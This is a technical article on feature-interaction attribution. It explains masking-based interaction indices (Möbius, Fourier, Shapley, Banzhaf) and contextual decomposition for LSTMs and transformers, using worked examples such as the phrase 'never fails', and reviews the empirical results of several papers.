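# Recovering token and phrase interactions in text classifiers and large language models

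## What an interaction between words is and how it is measured

Text classifiers and large language models both take in a text and return numbers. A sentiment classifier returns one score for "positive" and one for "negative". A language model returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Feature attribution, a part of interpretability research, traces such a number back to parts of the input. Its two best-known methods are SHAP and LIME. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. LIME fits a simple linear function to the model's outputs on altered copies of the text. Both produce marginal attributions, which give each word a single score but don't score combinations of words.

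Scoring words one at a time misses the effects they have together. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses a line from a film review as its running example, "Her acting never fails to impress". "Never" and "fails" each sound negative alone, but together they are clearly positive. An interaction is the part of a group's effect that remains after subtracting the effects of its smaller parts, and its order is the number of members in the group. Some methods measure interactions by hiding words and observing how the model's score changes. Others use the network's internal activations, as contextual decomposition does when it splits each one into a phrase's contribution and the rest. Exact definitions help with both approaches, and the simplest ones come from hiding words.

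### Scores on masked text

A feature is a unit of input to keep or hide, which can be a token, a word, a sentence or a whole document. Kang and colleagues used words for film reviews, and sentences for HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from several Wikipedia articles. A mask specifies which features to keep. The model receives those features, with the others replaced by a neutral token or removed.

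Throughout, S is the set of features that a mask keeps. Kang and colleagues introduce S as the masked positions but use it for the kept ones a few lines later. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much the same group, defines S as the kept features.

The value function f(S) is the model's score when only the features in S remain. Finding f(S) for one mask takes one query, meaning one run of the model on the masked input. Computation is usually measured in queries because running a large model accounts for most of it. A text with n features has 2ⁿ masks, so the example sentence, with six words as features, has 64.

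For a classifier the score is ready to hand. It is usually a logit, the raw number for a class before the model converts its scores into probabilities. A model that writes text needs one more step, since its output is a string. The name for a function that turns output text into a number, "scalarizer", comes from *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024). The common choice works as follows. Run the model once on the full prompt and store its answer, y, which consists of the tokens y₁ to y_L. For each mask, feed in the masked prompt followed by the stored answer, and read off the probability that the model gives each answer token in turn. The score is the sum of the logarithms:

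$$f(S)=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p\,(y_t \mid x_S,\; y_{<t})$$

Here x_S is the masked prompt and y_{<t} is the part of the answer before token t. During these queries, the model only scores an answer it has already generated. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this score and sums it over any chosen span, so it can explain a final answer separately from the reasoning before it. *ContextCite* (2024), a marginal method for passages in a prompt, applies the same idea to one statement of a response at a time.

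Other scalarizers are also used. Kang and colleagues use the negative log-perplexity, which is the sum above divided by L. Because the stored answer has a fixed length, this divides every interaction by the same number and doesn't change their ranking. For a true-or-false puzzle, they subtracted the log-probability of "False" from that of "True". If a provider returns text without probabilities, the scalarizer has to compare texts, for instance by measuring how similar the new answer is to the stored one.

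A log-probability score tracks only one answer. If hiding a sentence makes the model switch to a different answer, f measures the drop in the original answer's log-probability but gives no information about the new answer. An interaction depends on the choice of score, including its scale, as well as on the model and the input. Suppose a classifier's log-odds start at 0 and each of two words adds 1. The effects add up exactly on the log-odds scale, so there is no interaction. On the probability scale, the score is 0.50 with neither word, 0.73 with one and 0.88 with both. The second word adds less than the first, which gives an interaction of −0.08.

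The scores also depend on what replaces a masked word. In a test in *OmniTrace* (2026), hiding a random passage lowered the score by 1.70 nats (units of natural logarithm) per token when one average embedding replaced all its tokens, but by only 0.03 when blank tokens replaced them. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) trace such distortions to inputs unlike the model's training data and warn that the distortions carry over into the attribution scores.

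### Two words, four scores

If "Her acting … to impress" stays in place and only "never" and "fails" vary, there are four possible masks, and four queries give the score f for each. Using invented numbers for illustration, f is 0 with neither word, −1 with "never" alone, −1.5 with "fails" alone and 2 with both.

If the two words acted separately, their effects of −1 and −1.5 would add up to −2.5. The model's score is 2. The gap of 4.5 is the interaction, and the general recipe for a pair is

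f(both) − f("never") − f("fails") + f(neither) = 2 + 1 + 1.5 + 0 = 4.5.

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) uses the standard name for this quantity, the discrete derivative. As the name suggests, it can also be read as the change in one word's effect when the other word is present. Adding "never" lowers the score by 1 when "fails" is hidden and raises it by 3.5 when "fails" is present, a difference of 4.5. The difference is the same with the roles reversed, since adding "fails" changes the score by −1.5 without "never" and by 3 with it. A positive interaction means that each word increases the other's contribution. A negative one often means that the words are redundant, as when a review contains both "superb" and "excellent" and the second adds little.

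A word's Shapley value is the average change in score when that word is added, taken over every order in which the words can be added one at a time. If "never" comes first, it contributes −1 and "fails" then contributes 3. If "fails" comes first, it contributes −1.5 and "never" then contributes 3.5. The averages are 1.25 for "never" and 0.75 for "fails", which sum to the full change in score, 2, as Shapley values always do. Both are positive, so a marginal method marks both words as praise.

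The positive score for "never" is defensible, because hiding the word in the full sentence lowers the model's sentiment score by 3.5 points. But a model with outputs of 0, 1.25, 0.75 and 2 on the same four masks would have identical Shapley values, even though it would score "never" as positive on its own. To predict how an edit to the sentence would change the output, you need to know which of the two models you have.

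This can be measured with a surrogate, a simple function fitted to the model's outputs on masked versions of one input. The surrogate's faithfulness, written R², is the share of the variance in those outputs that it predicts. The best surrogate that gives each word one fixed effect predicts −1.125 for neither word, 0.125 for "never" alone, −0.375 for "fails" alone and 0.875 for both, with an R² of only 0.30. The Shapley values do worse when used as a surrogate. They predict 1.25 for "never" alone and 0.75 for "fails" alone, but the actual scores are −1 and −1.5. Their R² is −0.41, which is worse than predicting the average score for every mask.

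The toy example is harder to approximate with one score per word than most real text. On film reviews of 8 to 15 words, Kang and colleagues measured an R² of 0.84 for the best one-score-per-word surrogate of a small sentiment classifier, so adding up word scores approximates that classifier fairly well. On HotpotQA inputs of 8 to 15 sentences, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the figure was 0.38. The two tests differ in model as well as task, but a lower R² is expected when an answer depends on combining facts. Negative R² values also occur on real text, where SHAP's was −0.25 for reviews of 32 to 63 words. Kang and colleagues find this unsurprising, since Shapley values have to add up to the score of the whole text but need not match the scores of its fragments.

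### AND terms and parity terms

With more than two words, we need to account for groups of every size. Two expansions do this, and each contains exactly the same information as the full list of scores.

The Möbius expansion writes the score as a sum of AND terms. Every group of features T gets a weight m(T), which counts only when the mask keeps every member of the group:

$$f(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S} m(T),\qquad m(T)=\sum_{R\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|R|}f(R)$$

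The vertical bars denote the number of features in a set. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) works out the case of two features with arbitrary scores, where the weight on the pair is the four-term formula above. For "never fails", the Möbius coefficients are 0 for the empty set, −1 for "never", −1.5 for "fails" and 4.5 for the pair. Each word alone lowers the score slightly, and having both adds a large positive amount. These coefficients also explain the misleading Shapley values. The Shapley value divides each AND term equally among its members, so "never" gets −1 plus half of 4.5, which is 1.25, and "fails" gets −1.5 plus the other half, which is 0.75.

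The Fourier expansion uses parity terms, also known as XOR terms:

$$f(S)=\sum_{T}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T),\qquad F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}f(S)$$

The term for a group T has a plus sign if the mask keeps an even number of the group's members and a minus sign if it keeps an odd number. For the pair, the masks that keep neither word or both get a plus sign and the other two get a minus sign, so F = (0 + 1 + 1.5 + 2)/4 = 1.125. For "never" alone, the two masks that keep "never" get a minus sign, so F = (0 + 1 − 1.5 − 2)/4 = −0.625. The other two values of F are calculated the same way.

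| Group | Score when the mask keeps only this group | Möbius coefficient (AND) | Fourier coefficient (XOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither word | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |
| "never" | −1 | −1 | −0.625 |
| "fails" | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.375 |
| "never" and "fails" | 2 | 4.5 | 1.125 |

Under this convention, a negative single-word Fourier coefficient means that the word raises the score on average, because keeping the word flips its term to a minus. If S stood for the masked words instead, every coefficient of odd order would change sign and those of even order would stay the same. This is a good reason to check the convention before interpreting a published sign.

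Möbius coefficients are easier to read than Fourier coefficients, but m(T) depends only on masks that keep nothing outside T. In a 200-word review, the coefficient of a pair therefore describes how the model responds to texts with at most two words left. Möbius coefficients are also more sensitive to noise. A coefficient of order five adds and subtracts 32 outputs at full weight, so their errors accumulate, whereas a Fourier coefficient is an average over all the masks. Kang and colleagues give this as their reason for searching in the Fourier basis and converting to AND terms afterwards.

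The parity functions are also orthonormal, so the variance of the score over random masks equals the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients, excluding the one for the empty set. In the example, the squares are 0.39 and 0.14 for the single words and 1.27 for the pair. The pair accounts for 70% of the variance, which is the part that the best surrogate with one score per word does not explain.

Conversion between the two is mechanical. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria*, derive the rule

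$$m(T)=(-2)^{|T|}\sum_{R\supseteq T}F(R)$$

For "never" this gives −2 × (−0.625 + 1.125) = −1, as it should. An expansion is called sparse when few of its coefficients are not close to zero, and the rule implies that a function can be sparse in one basis but not in the other. An AND of five words with weight 4.5 is a single Möbius term, but it spreads over 32 Fourier terms of size 0.14 each. Similarly, a parity of five words is a single Fourier term that spreads over 32 Möbius terms. The difference hardly matters for small groups of words, but it can determine whether a search succeeds for large ones.

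### Averaging over contexts

So far the other four words have stayed fixed. Let them vary, and "never fails" no longer has a single interaction. It has one for each context C, where a context is a choice of which of the other words to keep. The discrete derivative extends directly:

$$\Delta_T f(C)=\sum_{L\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|L|}f(C\cup L)$$

An interaction index is a rule for averaging these values over contexts. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, treat the whole family as weighted sums of discrete derivatives, where the weights depend only on the sizes of the context, the group and the input. For a group T among n features, the two most common members of the family are these:

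$$I_{\text{Shapley}}(T)=\sum_{C}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|T|-|C|)!}{(n-|T|+1)!}\,\Delta_T f(C),\qquad I_{\text{Banzhaf}}(T)=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-|T|}}\sum_{C}\Delta_T f(C)$$

Both sums run over every set C of features outside T. The Banzhaf interaction index is a plain average, while the Shapley interaction index gives each context size the same total weight and divides it equally among the contexts of that size. In the six-word sentence, the pair has 16 contexts, and Banzhaf gives each a weight of 1/16. Shapley gives 1/5 to the context with all four other words present, 1/5 to the context with none, and divides the remaining 3/5 among the other fourteen. The Shapley index therefore gives more weight than the Banzhaf index to nearly whole and nearly empty texts, and less to half-masked ones.

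The difference can be large. Suppose the pair's interaction is 4.5 when all four other words are present and zero when any of them is missing. The Shapley interaction index is then 4.5/5 = 0.9, and the Banzhaf index is 4.5/16, about 0.28. The Möbius coefficient of the pair is 0 because it measures the interaction only in the empty context, and the whole 4.5 is assigned to a single term of order six. All three numbers correctly describe the same model. If the interaction were 4.5 in every context, all three would be 4.5.

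The Banzhaf index has a simple Fourier form, and it is one to copy with care:

$$I_{\text{Banzhaf}}(T)=(-2)^{|T|}F(T)$$

In the two-word version of the example, the pair gets 4 × 1.125 = 4.5. Grabisch and Labreuche prove the rule, and Kang and colleagues derive it again in an appendix. The conversion table in *ProxySPEX* misprints it as −2F(T) for groups of any size, but that formula holds only for single features. Applied to "never fails", it would give −2.25, which is half the size and has the wrong sign, so two words that reinforce each other would look redundant. For the single words, it correctly gives Banzhaf values of 1.25 and 0.75. These equal the Shapley values because there are only two features. With three or more, Banzhaf and Shapley values can differ.

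Under either index, scores of different orders do not add up to the full change in score. The Shapley values of "never" and "fails" sum to 2, which is the full change, and adding the pair's 4.5 would make 6.5. Tsai and colleagues consider this a serious defect. Their index, Faith-Shap, and the older Shapley-Taylor index both restore the sum by dividing the total among groups up to a chosen order. Tsai and colleagues also explain why so many indices exist. For single features, only the Shapley value meets four natural requirements: linearity, symmetry, a zero for features without influence, and scores that add up to the total. Many indices for groups meet the same four requirements, and each adds a further condition that singles it out. The choice of measure has to depend on the purpose. Möbius coefficients are suited to rebuilding the score term by term, and the Banzhaf index to measuring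 typical behaviour under random masking.

### How many groups there are

None of this is hard for two words, but it becomes difficult for long inputs because they contain so many groups of words. A text of 100 words contains 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and 75,287,520 groups of five, and a text of 1,000 words contains more than eight trillion groups of five. Butler and colleagues give the number of possible order-five interactions for 100 words as 100⁵, or ten billion, but that figure includes every ordering of the same five words and groups that use a word more than once.

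The number of queries grows with the size of the word groups being measured. Computing every Möbius coefficient up to order two for a 100-word text requires the model's score for every mask that keeps at most two words. That is 5,051 queries, which take under a minute at 100 queries a second. Going up to order five takes about 79 million queries, or nine days for a single text at the same rate, and each query gives the model a text with at least 95 of its 100 words missing.

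Interactions averaged over contexts take even more queries to compute exactly. A single pair among 100 words has 2⁹⁸ contexts, so its exact Shapley or Banzhaf interaction requires all 2¹⁰⁰ masks, or roughly 10³⁰ queries. Thies and colleagues computed exact values to test their estimator, but they evaluated every mask only for inputs of up to 25 features, which have up to 33 million masks.

Any method for longer texts therefore has to rely on an assumption about which interactions are large. It may include only interactions between neighbouring words, or only pairwise interactions. Sparse Fourier recovery instead relies on nearly all the coefficients being close to zero, and uses masks designed to find the few that are not.

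## Splitting a network's activations into a phrase's part and the rest

Contextual decomposition (CD) avoids the problem of too many masks by running the network once on the whole, unmasked text. It tracks a chosen phrase through the network's computation, splitting each activation into a part that comes from the phrase and a part that involves anything else. This requires access to the network's weights and a separate rule for each kind of operation. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) worked out the first set of rules in *Beyond Word Importance*, for sentiment classifiers that use a type of network called the LSTM.

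### How an LSTM combines words

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reads a text one word at a time. It carries two vectors from each word to the next: a cell state c, which serves as its memory, and a hidden state h, which it passes on to the rest of the network. When the word with vector x_t arrives, the network computes

$$f_t=\sigma(W_f x_t+V_f h_{t-1}+b_f),\qquad i_t=\sigma(W_i x_t+V_i h_{t-1}+b_i)$$

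$$o_t=\sigma(W_o x_t+V_o h_{t-1}+b_o),\qquad g_t=\tanh(W_g x_t+V_g h_{t-1}+b_g)$$

$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

The sigmoid function σ gives values between 0 and 1, tanh gives values between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate f_t controls how much of the old memory is kept. The candidate g_t holds new content, and the input gate i_t controls how much of it enters the memory. The output gate o_t controls how much of the memory reaches h_t. After the last word, at step T, a final matrix W turns h_T into one logit per class.

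Many of the interactions between words come from the multiplications. When the network processes "fails" after "never", the hidden state from "never" feeds into both the input gate and the candidate. The network multiplies these two, so what "fails" adds to the memory depends on the word before it.

### Tracking a phrase through the gates

Choose a phrase, such as "never fails". CD writes both states at every step as sums:

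$$h_t=\beta_t+\gamma_t,\qquad c_t=\beta^c_t+\gamma^c_t$$

The β parts come from the phrase alone, and the γ parts involve at least one other word. All four start at zero, and CD updates them word by word alongside the network's own calculation. CD needs special rules for activation functions, because the tanh or sigmoid of a sum is not the sum of the separate values, and for products, because multiplying two sums produces terms that mix the phrase with other words.

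For the first problem, CD gives each input of the activation function its Shapley value, averaging over all orders as before. With two inputs, the share of the first is

$$L(y_1)=\tfrac12\big([\tanh(y_1)-\tanh(0)]+[\tanh(y_1+y_2)-\tanh(y_2)]\big)$$

Suppose the phrase supplies 1 to a tanh and the other words supply −0.5. Adding the phrase first raises the output from 0 to 0.76, and adding it second raises the output from −0.46 to 0.46, a change of 0.92. The phrase's share is the average of the two changes, 0.84. The same calculation gives the other words −0.38, so the shares sum to 0.46, which is the output with both included, tanh(0.5). The averaging takes little computation because there are never more than four inputs. But the phrase's share depends on what the other words supply, and Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) object in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* that a phrase's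 score therefore changes with its context.

Each gate also has a bias b, a constant that doesn't come from any word. Murdoch and colleagues got better results when they put the bias first in every ordering. A sigmoid gives 0.5 when its input is zero, and with the bias first this 0.5 can be attributed to the bias. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, average over all orderings instead. They argue that always putting the bias first makes its share independent of the size of the other inputs, which tends to inflate that share. The change made no qualitative difference to their conclusions.

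Each gate is now a sum of three parts: one from the phrase, one from the other words and one from the bias. The current word counts towards the phrase if it belongs to it, and towards the other words if not. The candidate has the same three parts, and the old memory has two. Multiplying everything out gives 15 products at each step, which the 2018 rules assign as follows:

| Part of the gate | Old memory: phrase | Old memory: other words | Candidate: phrase | Candidate: other words | Candidate: bias |
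|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phrase | β | γ | β | γ | β |
| other words | γ | γ | γ | γ | γ |
| bias | β | γ | β | γ | γ |

The forget gate multiplies the old memory, and the input gate multiplies the candidate. A product goes to β if it has a factor from the phrase and none from the other words, as five of the 15 products do. The 2018 rules put the product of two biases, which involves no word, in γ.

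In an invented example, one neuron's input gate at one step is 0.6, the sum of 0.2 from the phrase, −0.1 from the other words and 0.5 from the bias. The candidate is 0.4, the sum of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1 from the same three sources. The network adds 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 to its memory. The phrase's part is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.44, and the remaining six products sum to −0.20. The phrase's part is almost twice the total because the products involving other words have a negative sum.

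Words after the phrase contribute nothing of their own to β, though they can still make the network forget the phrase. If a later "but" lowers the forget gate and so weakens the memory of an earlier clause, CD assigns that loss to γ, and the clause keeps most of its score.

To get from the cell state to the hidden state, CD splits tanh(c_t) with the two-input formula and multiplies both parts by the whole output gate. Murdoch and colleagues could have split the output gate too, but found that it didn't improve the results. At the last word, the logits are

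$$W h_T=W\beta_T+W\gamma_T$$

and Wβ_T is the phrase's score. It is on the logit scale, so it reads like a coefficient in logistic regression.

### From phrase scores to an interaction

Write s(p) for the score Wβ_T that CD gives a phrase p. The interaction between two parts of a phrase is the score of the whole minus the scores of the parts:

$$I(\text{never},\text{fails})=s(\text{never fails})-s(\text{never})-s(\text{fails})$$

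The discrete derivative has a fourth term, for the text with neither word. CD doesn't need one, because β stays at zero when the phrase is empty. A more important difference is that CD takes all three of its scores from the intact sentence, whereas masking gets the score for "fails" alone by running the model on a text without "never". CD therefore avoids running the network on unnatural fragments, but its result depends on the assignment rules in the table as well as on the model.

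A decomposition takes about as much computation as one run of the network, so measuring an interaction between two words takes about as much as three queries, however long the text is. A 40-word review contains 820 unbroken phrases, and CD can score them all in about 820 passes, which is too few to mask every combination of just ten words.

### The 2018 experiments

Murdoch and colleagues trained LSTMs on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and on Yelp reviews. The SST reviews are 2 to 52 words long, and people labeled the sentiment of each whole review and of every phrase in its parse tree. The LSTM classified 87.2% of these reviews correctly. The Yelp reviews average 160 words, and the LSTM misclassified 4.6% of them. For the explanations, they used only Yelp reviews of up to 40 words.

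They compared CD with four methods that score single words. The gradient baseline multiplies each word's vector by the gradient of the output. Leave-one-out replaces a word's vector with zeros and records the change in log-probability. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral text (here, a row of full stops) to the real one. Cell decomposition is an earlier LSTM method by Murdoch and Arthur Szlam that splits the output into one term per word.

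The first experiment checked single words. A logistic regression on word counts gives every word a coefficient, and a good explanation of the LSTM should roughly agree with it. The correlations were as follows:

| Method | SST | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.375 | 0.336 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.510 | 0.358 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 |

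CD comes first on SST by a small margin and second on Yelp. This comparison is only a sanity check, because a logistic regression gives "fails" the same coefficient in every review. Matching its coefficients therefore doesn't show that a method can find interactions, and an LSTM that had learned more about context would match them less closely.

The next experiment looked for short phrases that contain a word of the opposite sentiment. For example, "used to be my favorite" is negative, but "favorite" is strongly positive, with a regression coefficient in the 93rd percentile. CD scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the four other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or very negative. To find out whether this was typical, Murdoch and colleagues searched the Yelp reviews for phrases of up to five words that had a strong sentiment and contained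 a part with a strong opposite sentiment. CD's scores for the positive and negative opposing parts had clearly separate distributions, while the other methods' scores had nearly identical ones.

A third experiment applied the idea to whole clauses. One SST review, for example, praises an actress, "It's easy to love Robin Tunney", and then criticizes her choice of roles. The experiment used all reviews that contain a phrase of between one third and two thirds of their length whose human label is the opposite of the review's. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measured how well each method's scores separated the positive phrases from the negative ones. It is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so 1 means that some threshold separates them perfectly. In the one-sided version used here, a method that gets the order backwards scores 0. CD scored 0.74, the gradient baseline 0.61,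 leave-one-out 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33. Cell decomposition scored 0 because it tended to give the negative phrases higher scores than the positive ones. Integrated gradients marked 87% of the positive phrases as negative.

CD leads clearly, but the task suits its design. CD assigns every product of the clause with other words to γ, so the second half of the Tunney review can do little to lower the first half's score. Leave-one-out measures how the prediction changes when words are removed, which is a legitimate question with a different answer, as the example of "never" showed. The experiment shows that CD is better at recovering what a clause expresses on its own, but not that the other methods misdescribe the effect of deleting it.

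### Negation

The negation experiment comes closest to measuring interactions directly. Murdoch and colleagues searched the SST training set for phrases of fewer than ten words that split into two parts in the parse tree. The first part had to have a negation such as "not", "never" or "lacks" among its first two words, and the second had to have a clear sentiment. Because the labels are noisy, they also accepted some phrases whose second part merely contained a non-neutral phrase. They sorted the results by the label of the whole phrase, so "isn't a bad film" is a positive negation and "isn't very interesting" is a negative one.

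They computed each phrase's interaction score by subtracting the CD scores of the negation and the part it negates from the score of the whole phrase. For comparison, they computed the same score for all phrases of fewer than five words. The scores of positive and negative negations formed two distinct groups, near opposite ends of the comparison distribution. So the LSTM had learned something that acts specifically on negated phrases, and CD's interaction score captures it with the right sign.

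Leave-one-out was the only other method in the comparison that could produce an interaction score. Its scores for positive and negative negations overlapped noticeably around zero, so it missed many of them. The evidence consists of plotted distributions with no error rate, so the size of CD's advantage is hard to state. The phrases also came from the LSTM's training data.

Before it produces a score, CD produces a vector, β_T, which Murdoch and colleagues used to look for similar phrases. For each word and two-part interaction, they averaged the vectors over the data and listed the nearest neighbours. The neighbours of "not bad" included "never dull", "n't drag" and "never fails", and those of "not entertaining" included "not funny" and "not engaging". The lists are anecdotal, but they suggest that the network represents different negations with similar meanings in similar ways.

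### Which products belong to the phrase

Sending a product to γ whenever another word is involved is a choice, and Jumelet and colleagues found it too strict for a language model that must make a verb agree with its subject. In "The boys near the car greet", the subject determines the form of the verb, but the words in between help determine when a verb should appear. Those words act on the gates, so the 2018 rules remove information about the subject from β.

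Their generalised version moves two entries in the table from γ to β. One is old memory from the phrase multiplied by the other words' part of the forget gate, and the second is candidate content from the phrase multiplied by the other words' part of the input gate. In both, the content comes from the phrase and the other words only regulate it. Products in which the phrase regulates content from elsewhere stay in γ. They also split the output gate and assign the product of two biases to the phrase while the network is reading the phrase.

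They used these rules to study a two-layer LSTM trained on Wikipedia. Its preference for a plural verb depended heavily on the subject, but its preference for a singular verb did not, so the singular appears to be the default. They found a similar default to masculine pronouns. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) later based a measure of interaction on CD to study how LSTMs learn.

Under both sets of rules, the phrase's part and the rest add up exactly to the network's output, so exactness is not a reason to choose one set over the other. The rules partly determine what a CD score measures, so two CD scores are comparable only if the same rules produced them.

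### Rules for deeper networks

Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, extended CD to other architectures so that its scores could guide agglomerative clustering, which joins words into a tree. They require the two parts to add up to the true activation after every layer. A direct extension of the LSTM rules did poorly on deep image classifiers, producing noisy maps and very large scores in parts of the image that should not have mattered, so they changed two rules.

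The first concerns biases. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix M and adds a bias b. The matrix acts on β and γ separately, and the bias is now divided in proportion to the sizes of the results:

$$\beta_{\text{new}}=M\beta+\frac{|M\beta|}{|M\beta|+|M\gamma|}\,b$$

with the rest going to γ. If the phrase yields 3, the other words yield −1 and the bias is 0.4, the phrase gets three quarters of the bias and ends at 3.3. The other words end at −0.9.

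The second change replaces averaging over orderings for ReLU, the activation function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

$$\beta_{\text{new}}=\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta),\qquad \gamma_{\text{new}}=\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta+\gamma)-\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta)$$

If β = 2 and γ = −3, the true output is 0. Averaging gives the phrase 1 and the other words −1. The new rule gives the phrase 2, which is what it would produce alone, and the other words −2. If β = −1 and γ = 3, averaging gives the phrase −0.5, and the new rule gives it 0.

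These rules bring CD close to running the network on the phrase alone. It still differs in how it divides the biases and, in image networks, in how it handles max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each region. CD finds the position of that value using the full input, then takes both parts' values from that position. Singh and colleagues compared CD with a method that blanks out everything except the chosen patch of an image, and found the two similar in early layers and increasingly different in later ones.

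Their evidence for the new rules is heat maps from a handful of images. On their smaller networks, including the one for SST, the changes made little difference. But Jin and colleagues found that phrase scores for an LSTM had a correlation of 0.473 with SST's human phrase labels under the 2018 rules and only 0.186 under the newer ones. Differences in implementation may explain part of the disagreement. Singh and colleagues state the activation rule for ReLU, which a standard LSTM doesn't contain, whereas Jin and colleagues describe it as a rule for activation functions in general.

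### What makes transformers difficult

Transformers, the architecture behind BERT and today's large language models, have no recurrent memory. Words affect one another through attention. For each token i, an attention head compares a query vector q_i with the key vectors k_j of the tokens in the text, turns the results into weights α_ij that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of their value vectors v_j:

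$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad y_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}v_j$$

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors. The values split into β and γ, but the attention weights don't. The product of query and key has four terms, two of which mix the phrase with other words. The softmax then exponentiates these products and divides by their sum over all tokens, so every word affects every weight to some extent.

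Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*, at first left the weights whole and split only the values:

$$\beta_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\beta^v_j,\qquad \gamma_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\gamma^v_j$$

They found this easier to implement and reliable in practice, but it has a serious drawback for measuring interactions. With fixed weights, the attention output is a plain sum, so the β of "never fails" at this step is exactly the β of "never" plus the β of "fails". Subtracting the scores of the parts from the score of the whole therefore gives zero for this step, even if the model handles negation by changing where a token attends. Only later non-linear operations can produce an interaction.

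Layer normalisation causes a smaller problem of the same kind. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The mean splits into a phrase's part and the rest, but the standard deviation involves squares, so it depends on both parts together. Jin and colleagues, in their variant of CD, get better results by treating the divisor as a constant when the phrase is short, assuming that a few words hardly change it. They don't split the softmax either.

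In tests by Jin and colleagues, the correlation between CD's phrase scores and human labels was only 0.307 on BERT, a transformer, compared with 0.473 on an LSTM. The newer rules raised the BERT figure to 0.370. Hiding the phrase and recording the change in the output did better than either version of CD on both models, with correlations of 0.408 on BERT and 0.490 on the LSTM. On a dataset about relations between people and organisations, CD's word scores for BERT had almost no correlation (0.005) with the coefficients of a linear model.

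Hsu and colleagues offer more favourable but weaker evidence. The phrases that their version scored highest on SST, such as "a beautiful madness" and "but lead nowhere", have the expected sentiment. Eleven graduate students ranked four kinds of explanation by how much each helped them trust the model. They preferred CD to SHAP and LIME, and ranked it level with or slightly ahead of integrated gradients.

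### From phrases to attention heads

The transformer version has had more success with a different question. Instead of a phrase, the starting point can be an internal component such as an attention head. Hsu and colleagues use this to find circuits, meaning small sets of components that account for a model's behaviour on a task. They first compute each head's average activation over a reference set of texts. For a given input, γ starts as this average and β as the deviation from it. The algorithm then works backwards:

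1. Take the output logits as the target.
2. For each earlier head, carry its β forward to the target and record the average absolute size of what arrives.
3. Keep the heads with the largest values and make them the new targets.
4. Repeat until there are no earlier heads.

CD measures one head's effect on a target in one run of the model, instead of the two needed by path patching, an established alternative. On a BERT model that grades prostate cancer from pathology reports, CD took just under two hours to build one level of the circuit, while path patching took more than three and a half. CD's circuit of 30 heads recovered 46.0% of the full model's output for the correct class. Path patching's circuit recovered 41.9% with only 18 heads, so these results are weak evidence about which method chooses heads better.

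*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* revises the method to split the queries, keys and softmax as well. It tests the method on three tasks for which other researchers had already mapped circuits by hand. In one, GPT-2 small has to complete "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". CD's ranking of heads matched the hand-made circuits with an average area under the ROC curve of 97% across the tasks, where 50% is chance, and the search took seconds instead of hours. On a task about completing a range of years, CD's circuit scored 0.761 on the task's own measure, compared with 0.768 for the hand-made circuit and 0.817 for the full model.

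The revision also reports that after many layers, β and γ can grow large with opposite signs while their sum stays moderate, which makes the calculation unstable. Hsu and colleagues therefore set one of the two to zero at such positions and give the other the whole sum. The total remains correct, but the fix hides the fact that the chosen source and everything else had opposite effects. This may be harmless when ranking heads, but for a phrase like "never fails", where each word's sentiment opposes that of the whole phrase, it could remove part of the effect that CD is supposed to measure.

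*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues, 2026) continues the work on heads, applying the method to ordinary Indonesian text. No ready-made set of contrasting sentences exists there to supply the averages, so the paper averages over equal numbers of examples from each class. It also replaces the absolute size of β with a signed score, the projection of β onto the direction that favours the correct label over the others, because a head with a large β may push the model towards the wrong label.

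In Llama-3.2-1B, this selected about 63 of 512 heads for sentiment. When Nur'aini and colleagues replaced all other heads with their averages, the model kept 81% of its accuracy on Indonesian, compared with 43% when they kept the same number of random heads from outside the circuit. When they replaced the selected heads instead, the model lost 53% of its accuracy, compared with 14% for the random ones. The 3-billion-parameter model lost a similar 54%, but it also lost 31% when they replaced the heads with the most negative scores. Fine-tuning only the selected heads and the normalisation layers, about 2.4% of the parameters, transferred sentiment classification to related languages and best preserved the model's existing abilities. Fine-tuning heads outside the circuit sometimes reached the same accuracy in the new language.

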